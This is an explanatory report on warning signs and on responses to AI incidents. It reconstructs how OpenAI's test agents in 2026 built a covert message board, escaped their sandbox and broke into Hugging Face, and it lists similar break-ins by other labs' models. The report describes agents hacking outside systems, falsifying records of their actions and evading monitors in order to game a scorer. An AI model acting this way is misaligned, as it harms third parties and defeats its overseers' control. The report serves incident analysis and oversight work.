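# Reactive and proactive responses to AI incidents and warning signs

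## What is a warning sign of AI risk, and what does it mean to act before or after harm?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes cause harm, and sometimes act in unintended ways that could have caused harm. Companies and governments can prepare before anything goes wrong, based on forecasts and tests, act after a close call, or wait until people have been harmed. The choice matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, whether or not a company has released them. The harms that specialists fear from these models include help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. Some of these harms would be hard or impossible to undo.

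Unsettled terminology complicates arguments about when to act on AI risk. Two people can agree on every fact about an event and still disagree on whether it was an incident, a near miss or a warning.

### Incidents and near misses

In safety engineering, systematic hazard analysis is a family of methods for finding out how a system could fail. The glossary of *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies its terms to AI. A hazard is a state or set of conditions that can lead to a loss in unfavorable surroundings. An incident is an unplanned event that ends in a loss. A near miss is an unplanned event that did not end in a loss but could have under different conditions. For example, a worn brake line is a hazard, a crash is an incident, and a car stopping just short of a pedestrian is a near miss.

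AI policy has no agreed definition of an incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or damage to property. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes near harms and allegations. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions and lists the border between an incident and a near miss among the field's unsolved problems.

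Lawmakers have mostly chosen narrow definitions, which require that harm has occurred. The European Union's AI Act obliges companies to report "serious incidents", which include death, serious damage to health and breaches of fundamental rights. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, uses the term "critical safety incident". Most of the cases it covers also require harm, but one is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Narrow definitions leave out early signals, while broad ones can overwhelm officials with trivial reports. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, an account of an expert meeting in London in December 2025, calls the narrow definitions "damage-centered" and the broad ones "concern-centered".

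Defining an incident only by harm fits autonomous AI systems badly, because a system can far exceed its permissions without damaging anything. It makes more sense to define an incident as any event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its permissions. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but caused little or none. An event can be both, as when a model escapes an isolated test environment but does nothing further.

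Each of these categories can also be divided into safety and security. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that safety work protects outsiders from an AI system, while security work protects the system from malicious outsiders. Security reporting schemes are therefore designed to collect information about the attacker. They can be a poor fit when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself) breaks into someone else's servers unprompted. The attacker is then a company's product, and that company may be the only party able to explain what the agent was doing.

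### Warning signs and warning shots

A warning sign is any observation that should raise the estimated chance of a later, larger harm. The result of an evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do, can be a warning sign even if no incident has occurred.

An observation should raise the estimated chance of harm if it is more likely to occur when harm is coming than when it is not. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a serious escape by a model within a year at 2 per cent, then sees behaviour that is four times as likely if an escape is coming as if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, moves the odds from 2 to 98 up to 8 to 98, a chance of about 7.5 per cent. The warning is real, because the estimated risk has nearly quadrupled, but there is still about a 92.5 per cent chance that no escape follows. Much of the difficulty with early action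 is that people who ignore a warning like this will usually see no harm follow.

A warning shot is a conspicuous event, harmful or not, that alerts many people to a larger danger to come. It is identified by its effect on an audience, whereas a warning sign is identified by what the evidence supports. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* separates research on the two, placing work on advance signs of sudden gains in capability under the technical study of AI and work on warning shots under the study of how perceptions change.

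AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term's first use in AI safety writing to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano. People have since used it in a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, a warning shot is any AI-caused event that inspires concern. In the narrow sense, the event must itself be disastrous. EA Forum's reference page *Warning shot* requires a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) by making people more worried about the next catastrophe. If an AI system tries to break out of its safeguards and its operators catch it before it does any harm, the event is a warning shot only in the broad sense.

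The same mismatch appears in examples from other technologies. AISafety.info calls the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant a notable warning shot, but AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) rates the harm from it as too small to measure, which rules it out under the narrow definition. The broad sense is more useful because the narrow one leaves no word for the alarming events that come before a catastrophe. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also uses the term in the broad sense when it describes the July 2026 break-in by the company's models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

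AI Impacts also separates out the "fire alarm", an event that creates common knowledge that action is due and socially acceptable. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and also knows that the others know it, so nobody fears looking foolish by acting first.

The writer Gwern, quoted in a comment on the essay *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, objects that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible has happened yet, so one observer may see a narrow escape where another sees a small bug that is easy to fix. This is a good objection to people who promise to take a risk seriously after a warning shot but never say what one would look like. It is weaker against warning signs, because a company or government can write down in advance which observations would count.

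### Six steps from sign to action

A warning prevents harm only if six things happen in order:

1. A sign occurs.
2. Someone detects it.
3. Someone interprets it correctly.
4. It reaches a person with authority.
5. That person decides to act.
6. The measure takes effect.

The response to a warning sign can often fail even when each step usually succeeds. If each of the five steps after the sign succeeds 90% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds only about 59% of the time. The total delay along the chain must also fit within the lead time, which is the interval between the first detectable sign of a danger and the last moment when action can prevent the harm.

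The chain can fail at the first step if a danger gives no sign, or no sign with a clear beginning. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) used ten AI incidents to test their procedure for deciding which events need an international response. It worked reliably for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was easy to identify. It worked less well for what they call standing conditions, which are harms that continue at a low level across a large population. For example, OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, but this did not begin on any particular day. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring such harms the way banks monitor fraud, by setting an expected level and raising the alarm when the actual level departs from it.

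Automated monitoring fails to detect many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of faults in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. More sensitive monitors would only partly solve this problem, because a person has to check each alert. Other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

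People can also see a warning sign and misread it. In one case that Gomez and colleagues examined, users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images per hour at the peak. A reviewer who scored each image separately might rate the harm as moderate, even though the overall pattern was severe. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes a harder, hypothetical case in which an AI system kills intensive-care patients in many hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, and by the time investigators find the common cause, much of the public has lost interest. In a case like this, even mass deaths could fail to register as a warning about AI.

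The fourth step concerns who reports a warning sign, and to whom. Gomez and colleagues include an allegation that OpenAI's internal systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and that the company did not alert the authorities. Their procedure also marked this case to be discarded, which suggests that a well-meant filter can block a warning sign as effectively as an inattentive manager can.

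A person with authority may receive a warning, understand it and still do nothing. Acting has definite disadvantages now and an uncertain benefit later, and rules may not let officials act until harm has occurred. *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997) examines the same difficulty in diplomacy, the gap between early warning of a crisis and the action it ought to prompt. Better detection does not close this gap, and it can make the record look worse by adding warnings that nobody acted on.

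Finally, the measure has to work in time. The Future Society describes AI response plans that nobody has rehearsed and staff who have forgotten their training. It adds that reporting duties without enforcement "document incidents faster without preventing them".

### Who watches and who decides

AI companies (here, developers of frontier models such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) train the models, run most of the evaluations and hold the logs. Gomez and colleagues describe a "detection asymmetry" in which, for most types of incident, the developer is almost the only party able to see the danger while it is still a hazard, but has the least incentive to report it.

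Outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, test models or investigate incidents, usually with access that the company has agreed to give. Government AI institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, also test models and advise ministers. These institutes depend on good relations with the companies and generally cannot compel them to do anything. Regulators apply the law. The European Commission does this for general-purpose models under the AI Act, and California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports under SB 53. According to The Future Society, technical expertise is concentrated in the institutes and enforcement powers in the regulators, with few established channels between them. As a result, the people best placed to interpret a warning sign often cannot decide how to respond to it.

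Legislatures write the laws that give regulators their powers and set what companies must report. Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, gather cases from news coverage, and some also take submissions from the public. They help reveal patterns across companies, but they mostly capture events that are already public and may never include a near miss inside a laboratory.

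### The scale from anticipatory to reactive

The idea of governing a technology before it causes harm long predates current concern about AI. Ramos (2014), in *Anticipatory Governance*, traces half a century of attempts to connect foresight with government, beginning with technological forecasting and "anticipatory democracy". The term "anticipatory governance" became common in science and technology studies, which examines how science and society affect each other. Macfarlane, in *Managing the Future Imaginary*, describes it as the field's shorthand for its own role in newer, more public-minded ways of managing emerging science.

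The standard account of anticipatory governance is David Guston's, in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), which grew out of the early history of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a US government research programme. Guston defines anticipatory governance as a capacity, spread widely through society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". It has three parts: foresight (exploring plausible futures), engagement (involving the public), and integration (bringing social and ethical questions into the laboratory while research is under way). Under this definition, people and institutions must be able to act on many kinds of input before their options run out, but they don't have to predict the future correctly. *Toward the Anticipatory Governance of Geoengineering* (Foley, Guston and Sarewitz, 2015) applied the idea to proposals for deliberately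 altering the climate.

Critics doubted that anticipatory governance could work for nanotechnology. They argued that the technology was too poorly defined to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that scholars who worked closely with scientists would come to share their hubris. Guston replied that the approach might not be a complete solution but could still steer technology in a more humane direction. The first two doubts apply to any young technology, since foresight about something poorly defined will also be vague.

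Applied to AI, anticipatory governance means using foresight, tests and early signs to prepare and act before a particular harm has occurred. A reactive response is one that begins because an incident has happened. Which label fits usually depends on which harm is meant. In the earlier example, operators catch an AI system trying to break out. If the company tightens its safeguards the next day, it is reacting to the attempt, but it is also acting ahead of a successful escape that might have come later. The same measure can therefore be reactive towards one event and anticipatory towards another, and the two labels mark the ends of a scale.

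| When action begins | Towards the event | Towards the larger harm | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sign | No event yet | Anticipatory | A company builds stronger isolation for models it expects to train next year |
| After a sign in a test | No incident yet | Anticipatory | An evaluation shows a dangerous ability, and the company delays release |
| After a near miss | Reactive | Anticipatory | Operators stop an attempted escape, and a government sets containment rules for all developers |
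| After limited harm | Reactive | Anticipatory, if worse could follow | An AI agent damages one firm's systems, and lawmakers require outside testing |
| After serious harm | Reactive | Reactive, except towards a repeat | A catastrophe occurs, and governments restrict the technology |

Aviation has moved along this scale over decades. SKYbrary's *Safety Management*, an article in an aviation safety encyclopedia, describes the system of the 1920s to the 1970s as "fly-fix-fly" and dates proactive safety management to the mid-1990s. International rules now require airlines to combine reactive methods of collecting safety data with proactive and predictive ones, according to SKYbrary's *Hazard Identification*. But the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, observes that organisations more often gather detailed data after something has gone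 wrong than from ordinary flights.

People can also decide how to respond before a warning sign appears. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specified measure if a specified sign of danger appears. Gomez and colleagues point to a similar rule in public health. The World Health Organization requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox immediately, so nobody has to argue during an emergency about whether one case is enough. Such a rule shortens the fifth step of the chain, but a doctor still has to recognise the disease.

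## What warnings did OpenAI have before its models broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. On July 20, a week after the intrusion ended, OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. By then its staff had come across related behaviour at least three times, starting in late May.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. It also switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have, to measure the models' full ability. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The research model did most of the damage. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and looked for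 ways to cheat.

### Who has examined the incident

Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. OpenAI's technical report gives dates for events inside the company from April to July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside view of what the agents did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

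The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment and spoke at length with nine of its researchers. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, many of them extremely long, and 1.2 million entries from the place where the agents left each other messages. This was too much to read in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. They caught it making errors and say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

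OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13 and could remove non-public information from the independent report. The investigation did not cover the company's safeguards, its own investigation, or the earlier incidents in training. The report is therefore good evidence about the agents but contains almost nothing about what people at OpenAI knew. The only detailed source on that is OpenAI itself, which has an obvious interest in the answer.

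### From the first odd behaviour to the restart on July 7

On May 8, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to get around the restriction and failed, but in the attempt it left a file in an internal store of software packages that many agents shared. OpenAI has since dated the earliest file of this kind to April 20. On May 12 another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own, and the store became an improvised message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart.

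By May 26 some agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around that date an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI has not named the team or said what it concluded or whom it told. Also on May 26, agents in a separate research run used strangers' leaked login details to write files to Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no link between this incident and the July attack, and does not say that anyone noticed the file writing at the time.

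Sixteen days later, on June 11, OpenAI started training a new "highly persistent" model, according to a timeline that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compiled from the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI also describes the research model that led the attack as highly persistent. If the team's observation had reached the people planning that training, they could have investigated the behaviour before it appeared in a more persistent model.

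On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the package store. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a systematic scan of its research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and to get into the network. Although the responders had found most of what would matter in the Hugging Face break-in two weeks later, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

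The run went on until the volume of agent activity knocked out the store late on July 4. On July 5 responders found an unauthorised account and other evidence that agents had taken over the store. The responders took the store offline that day, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the route the agents had used. On July 6 OpenAI told the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw. The replacement store started empty, so the message board disappeared as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or see why communication between agents mattered, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

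### The intrusion and its discovery

By July 8 agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 joined the board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They believed an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it.

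About 700 agents took part in the attack, which ran from July 11 to July 13. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not know about any of this while it was happening.

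Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data were affected. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' role only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around the package store. The agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected this with Hugging Face. On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved elsewhere. The responders contacted Hugging Face, which recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21.

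Even on July 19, when the staff did decide to stop the runs, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first shutdowns. In that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool.

### Where the response failed

The table compares the timing of each missed warning with July 11, when the intrusion began, and July 20, when OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents.

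| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did | What went wrong | Days to July 11 | Days to July 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents leaving messages and going online without permission | Nothing that OpenAI has reported | Seen but not passed on | 46 | 55 |
| June 27 | Agents using the message board and moving into the network | Let the run continue | Passed on but misread | 14 | 23 |
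| July 5 | Agents in control of the package store | Closed one route and resumed tests two days later | Treated as a narrow fault | 6 | 15 |

For Hugging Face, the time left before July 11 matters more, because nothing OpenAI did after that date could have fully protected it. Detection, one of the six steps between a sign and effective action, worked all three times. In May the warning apparently never reached anyone with the authority to act on it. In June the warning reached people who could have recommended a halt, but they did not understand what it meant. In July OpenAI decided quickly but based its decision on too narrow a diagnosis, so the measure did not hold.

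OpenAI paused its evaluations for two days in July, then restarted them without having explained the agents' behaviour. Stopping the run on June 27 might also have delayed the work by only two days. To use a pause well, someone had to ask why agents that were supposed to work alone were cooperating, and different teams held the information needed to answer that question.

OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident. It has since written clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run.

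### Warnings from employees

Two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives months before the agents broke out, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the key passage. The employees feared that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

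The reporters saw the messages, so the warning and the reply are well documented, but the claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards relies only on the workers' anonymous accounts. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, includes a response from OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri, who said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

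The two employees were right on one specific point, because OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct but did not run them on the evaluations that led to the attack. But nothing in the published passage suggests that they foresaw agents cooperating or attacking another company. It is also unclear how many other complaints the executives were receiving at the time.

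A later dispute could affect whether staff pass on the next warning. In early October OpenAI dismissed three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) adds that they had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but colleagues who believe the employees' account have a reason to keep quiet, even if it is false.

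### Had OpenAI got used to the abnormal?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in a joint of one of the booster rockets had failed, letting hot gas escape. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan showed that engineers had known about damage to these seals since 1981. Each time they found damage, they analysed it, decided the safety margin was sufficient and classed it as an acceptable risk. The next safe flight seemed to prove them right, and somewhat worse damage then looked normal too. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but their managers overruled them. In Vaughan's account, the managers broke no rules,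 and the organisation had come to treat a fault as normal while following its own procedures.

The decision of June 27 looks a little like this. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, and OpenAI calls it a long-standing problem found in all current frontier models. Staff who often see agents cheat could easily take a message board for another example of cheating. Models had also left their sandboxes before without doing serious harm. *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) describes two cases that companies disclosed in April and May. In one, an Anthropic model escaped after researchers told it to try, and e-mailed one of them about it. In the other, an OpenAI model got around its restrictions to post test results on a public site.

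OpenAI was also under schedule pressure, as NASA had been. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's risk framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, resigned and wrote about it in *The Atlantic*. 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026) summarises his complaint that the company rushed from one launch to the next without the careful control he thought it needed.

The comparison is weak in other respects. The shuttle engineers' standards slipped over more than four years, whereas only six weeks passed between the May observation and the July restart. Largely the same engineers reviewed the seals after each flight, but at OpenAI different people saw different parts of the problem. The responders on July 5 also did not accept what they found as normal, since they took the system down the same day. OpenAI has not published how its staff handled earlier misbehaviour in these tests,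 or whether they tolerated more of it over time, which would be needed to show that standards had slipped.

Another of Vaughan's ideas, "structural secrecy", fits the facts better. In a large organisation, the division of work can keep people from learning what their colleagues know, even when nobody is hiding anything. This would explain why the leaders handling the July 5 incident knew nothing about the message board that responders had identified on June 27. It also suggests that the organisation needs someone to combine the evidence its teams hold separately, whereas one that had grown used to a risk would need outsiders to question its judgement.

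### How clear were the signs beforehand?

All three warnings look obvious now, partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who learned how the war ended judged that outcome more likely than people who did not, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know the ending.

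To correct for this bias, one would need to know how many similar signs came to nothing, and no source gives that number. OpenAI does not report how many network scans its monitoring tool flags in a month, how often investigators trace one to a misbehaving agent, or how often on-call staff let such a run continue. Willison can see how a company might miss that a tiny subset of its agents had begun leaving each other messages in file names. Cotra, a specialist, titled her personal account of the investigation *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post, published the same day, says that they "should have". Both mention the benefit of hindsight.

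Even allowing for hindsight, some of these misses are more excusable than others. The first notes in May were faint signs among a vast number of files. The June 27 alert may have looked routine when it arrived, but responders investigated it and learned that supposedly isolated agents were communicating. It should therefore be compared with other investigations that ended in a similar finding, which are probably much rarer than scan alerts.

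Suppose, using invented numbers, that stopping a run delays testing by half a day and that the monitoring tool flags 200 scans a year. Stopping every flagged run would delay testing by 100 days. If investigation showed that isolated agents were communicating in only five of those runs, stopping just those five would delay testing by two and a half days. OpenAI could have accepted that delay even if most of the five turned out to be harmless. The excuse for not stopping a run is weakest for July 5, when responders knew that models under test had taken control of a shared system.

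OpenAI's new safeguards also benefit from hindsight. OpenAI says that the monitors it now runs on models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. But when it reviewed past runs, it tuned its monitoring to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, so a good result on the same incident is weak evidence that the monitors would catch something new. OpenAI also does not give the monitors' false alarm rate. And a page helps only if the person who receives it stops the run. On June 27 the staff already had two weeks' notice and a largely correct account of what the agents were doing.

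### Poor security or misaligned models?

People who have studied the incident disagree about whether the failure was ordinary poor security or misalignment, meaning that the models themselves tended to act in ways their developer did not intend.

The Stack's *As a viral post claims OpenAI fostered a secret AI civilization* takes the prosaic view that a team saw agents go online without permission and OpenAI took no decisive action. The company had also asked models to hack, removed their guardrails and given them a shared service connected to the outside. 杨 reports that Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, said OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating its rivals than protecting its systems. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, told Nolan that the models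 always pursued the goal they had been given, though in an unexpected way, and that he saw no sign that they were scheming or trying to mislead their users.

Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke on July 22, before the investigators published their evidence. The agents' instructions limited them to one particular flaw for each task. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, yet more than 90 per cent of the 533 active on the message board at the time joined in. A few refused. At least a fifth of the agents in the dataset showed interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent falsified it in small trials. They were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people, so his point partly holds. That scorer did not exist. OpenAI's actual scorer checked only the final answer, which the agents had worked out within hours.

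Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who co-founded the AI safety organisation LawZero, sees such behaviour as part of a trend. He told Nolan that recent frontier models cheat, lie and scheme more than earlier ones. OpenAI's analysis of its own training supports part of this. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they were not meant to touch, and they did so increasingly often during one training run.

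The events after July 6 are the best evidence against a purely security-based explanation, because they show that wiping the message board did not remove what the models had learned. OpenAI had closed the known route out and wiped the board, but within two days, agents that had trained while the old board existed found another way out and built a new board.

Stricter isolation might still have prevented the attack. OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems in this kind of test when they ran with the standard instructions and software of its public products. This suggests ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and in July a single agent found a way into Hugging Face that hundreds of others then used.

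The two explanations are compatible. OpenAI blames both misalignment and gaps in its safeguards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a critic of the company and former employee, also blames both, faulting its careless training and weak security.

Whether the problem was mainly security or mainly misalignment still affects what a company should do. If it was mainly security, OpenAI could repair the test environment and keep using the same models, and better-protected companies would have less to fear. If it was mainly misalignment, a stronger sandbox would protect outsiders only while the model was inside it. The model could show the same tendencies in products and customers' systems, so the company would also have to change how it trains models and re-examine the ones it already has. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security alone will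 not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

If a company treats misalignment as a security fault, it may see the behaviour return by another route, as OpenAI did on July 8. The opposite mistake, treating a security fault as misalignment, may delay research for months and leave open a hole that human attackers could also use. Better isolation helps in both cases and takes less time than retraining, so it makes sense to do that first and keep the models offline until someone has explained their behaviour. OpenAI did roughly this. It cut the test environment's outside connections on July 20, stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25, and later paused some of its other training.

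## Who found the other incidents of 2026, and what is lost when monitoring is split among many bodies?

OpenAI's admission on July 21 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face led other organisations to search their own records. By the end of September, the public knew of other cases from 2026 in which AI models had acted against real systems. Most had happened during security tests, and some were months old.

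The table lists the incidents in chronological order, with undated cases last. Irregular, which appears in several rows, is a company that AI developers hire to test their models' hacking ability.

| What happened | When | Who found it | When the public learned | Authority told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems | January | Anthropic, in August | September | Not reported |
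| Three other Claude models broke into three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic, July 23–24 | July 30 | Not reported |
| OpenAI agents used a dormant German wiki as a message board | Spring, for two months | Outside researchers | By September 5 | European Commission, on an undisclosed date |
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems | May | Irregular, which told Google in late July | September 18 | Not reported |
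| An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | Apparently OpenAI | Second half of September | Australian government |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models acted against real people and services during a UK government test | From July 25 | UK AI Security Institute, July 28 | August 4 | The institute is part of the government |
| An OpenAI model broke into a real website | Undated | Irregular, which told OpenAI on July 29 | August 4 | Not reported |
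| A Meta model broke into another company's systems | Undated | Irregular, in late July | August 5 | Not reported |
| OpenAI agents used several US government websites in unexpected ways | Undated | OpenAI | Second half of September | Not reported |
| Agents apparently from OpenAI tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website | Undated | Transluce, an outside research lab | Second half of September | Not reported |

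The UK AI Security Institute found its incident the fastest because it was watching its own test as it ran. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI (2026). The institute counted 19 events, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, names Anthropic as the other company whose models were involved.

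Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's announcement. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which turned up three break-ins within two days. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was online by mistake. The review missed the January break-in, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR to examine. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

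Hugging Face had detected its intruders itself, but the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. PyPI, a public software repository, had seen part of one incident. A Claude model had published a malicious package there, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. Anthropic had the transcript that explained the package, but nobody connected the two until Anthropic's search in July.

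Companies also waited to disclose what they knew. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* credits outside researchers with discovering the agents' roughly 18,000 posts, and cites a Reuters finding that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before the company said anything. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google felt its case did not require public disclosure. Google confirmed the break-ins after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the Medicare case public after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. The portal held only aggregate statistics, and the government said no personal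 information had been accessed.

Even less is known about what companies told regulators. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* noted in August that neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had notified a regulator.

### One contractor, four companies

Irregular built the test environments in all four Anthropic cases and in the cases where Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's models broke into real systems. For one exercise, it invented a company whose name matched a real internet domain. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that several customers' models mistook the real domain for part of the exercise. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) notes, however, that Irregular had no part in the Hugging Face break-in or in a separate incident during another firm's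 test of the Chinese model Kimi.

It is unclear whether earlier sharing could have prevented some of these cases, but the companies shared information quickly once Anthropic had found its break-ins. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular had notified all the companies concerned by the end of the month.

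Most of the delay came before that. If someone had spotted the January break-in at the time, Irregular could have closed the gap for all its customers before the April and May incidents. But nobody had a warning to share, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew what was in the logs. Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that logs of hacking tests are full of suspicious activity anyway. But Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that finding such things was essentially Irregular's job.

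OpenAI could have prompted the search sooner. Its staff had noticed by about May 26 that agents were going online without permission. If OpenAI had told its rivals then, and Anthropic had reacted as quickly as it did in July, the search would have started before the end of May. That would have been too late to prevent the January and April cases, and perhaps Google's, but in time to stop any later ones. Anthropic might well have reacted more slowly, though, because a private note about a few agents getting online would have been easier to set aside than July's spectacular attack on a well-known company.

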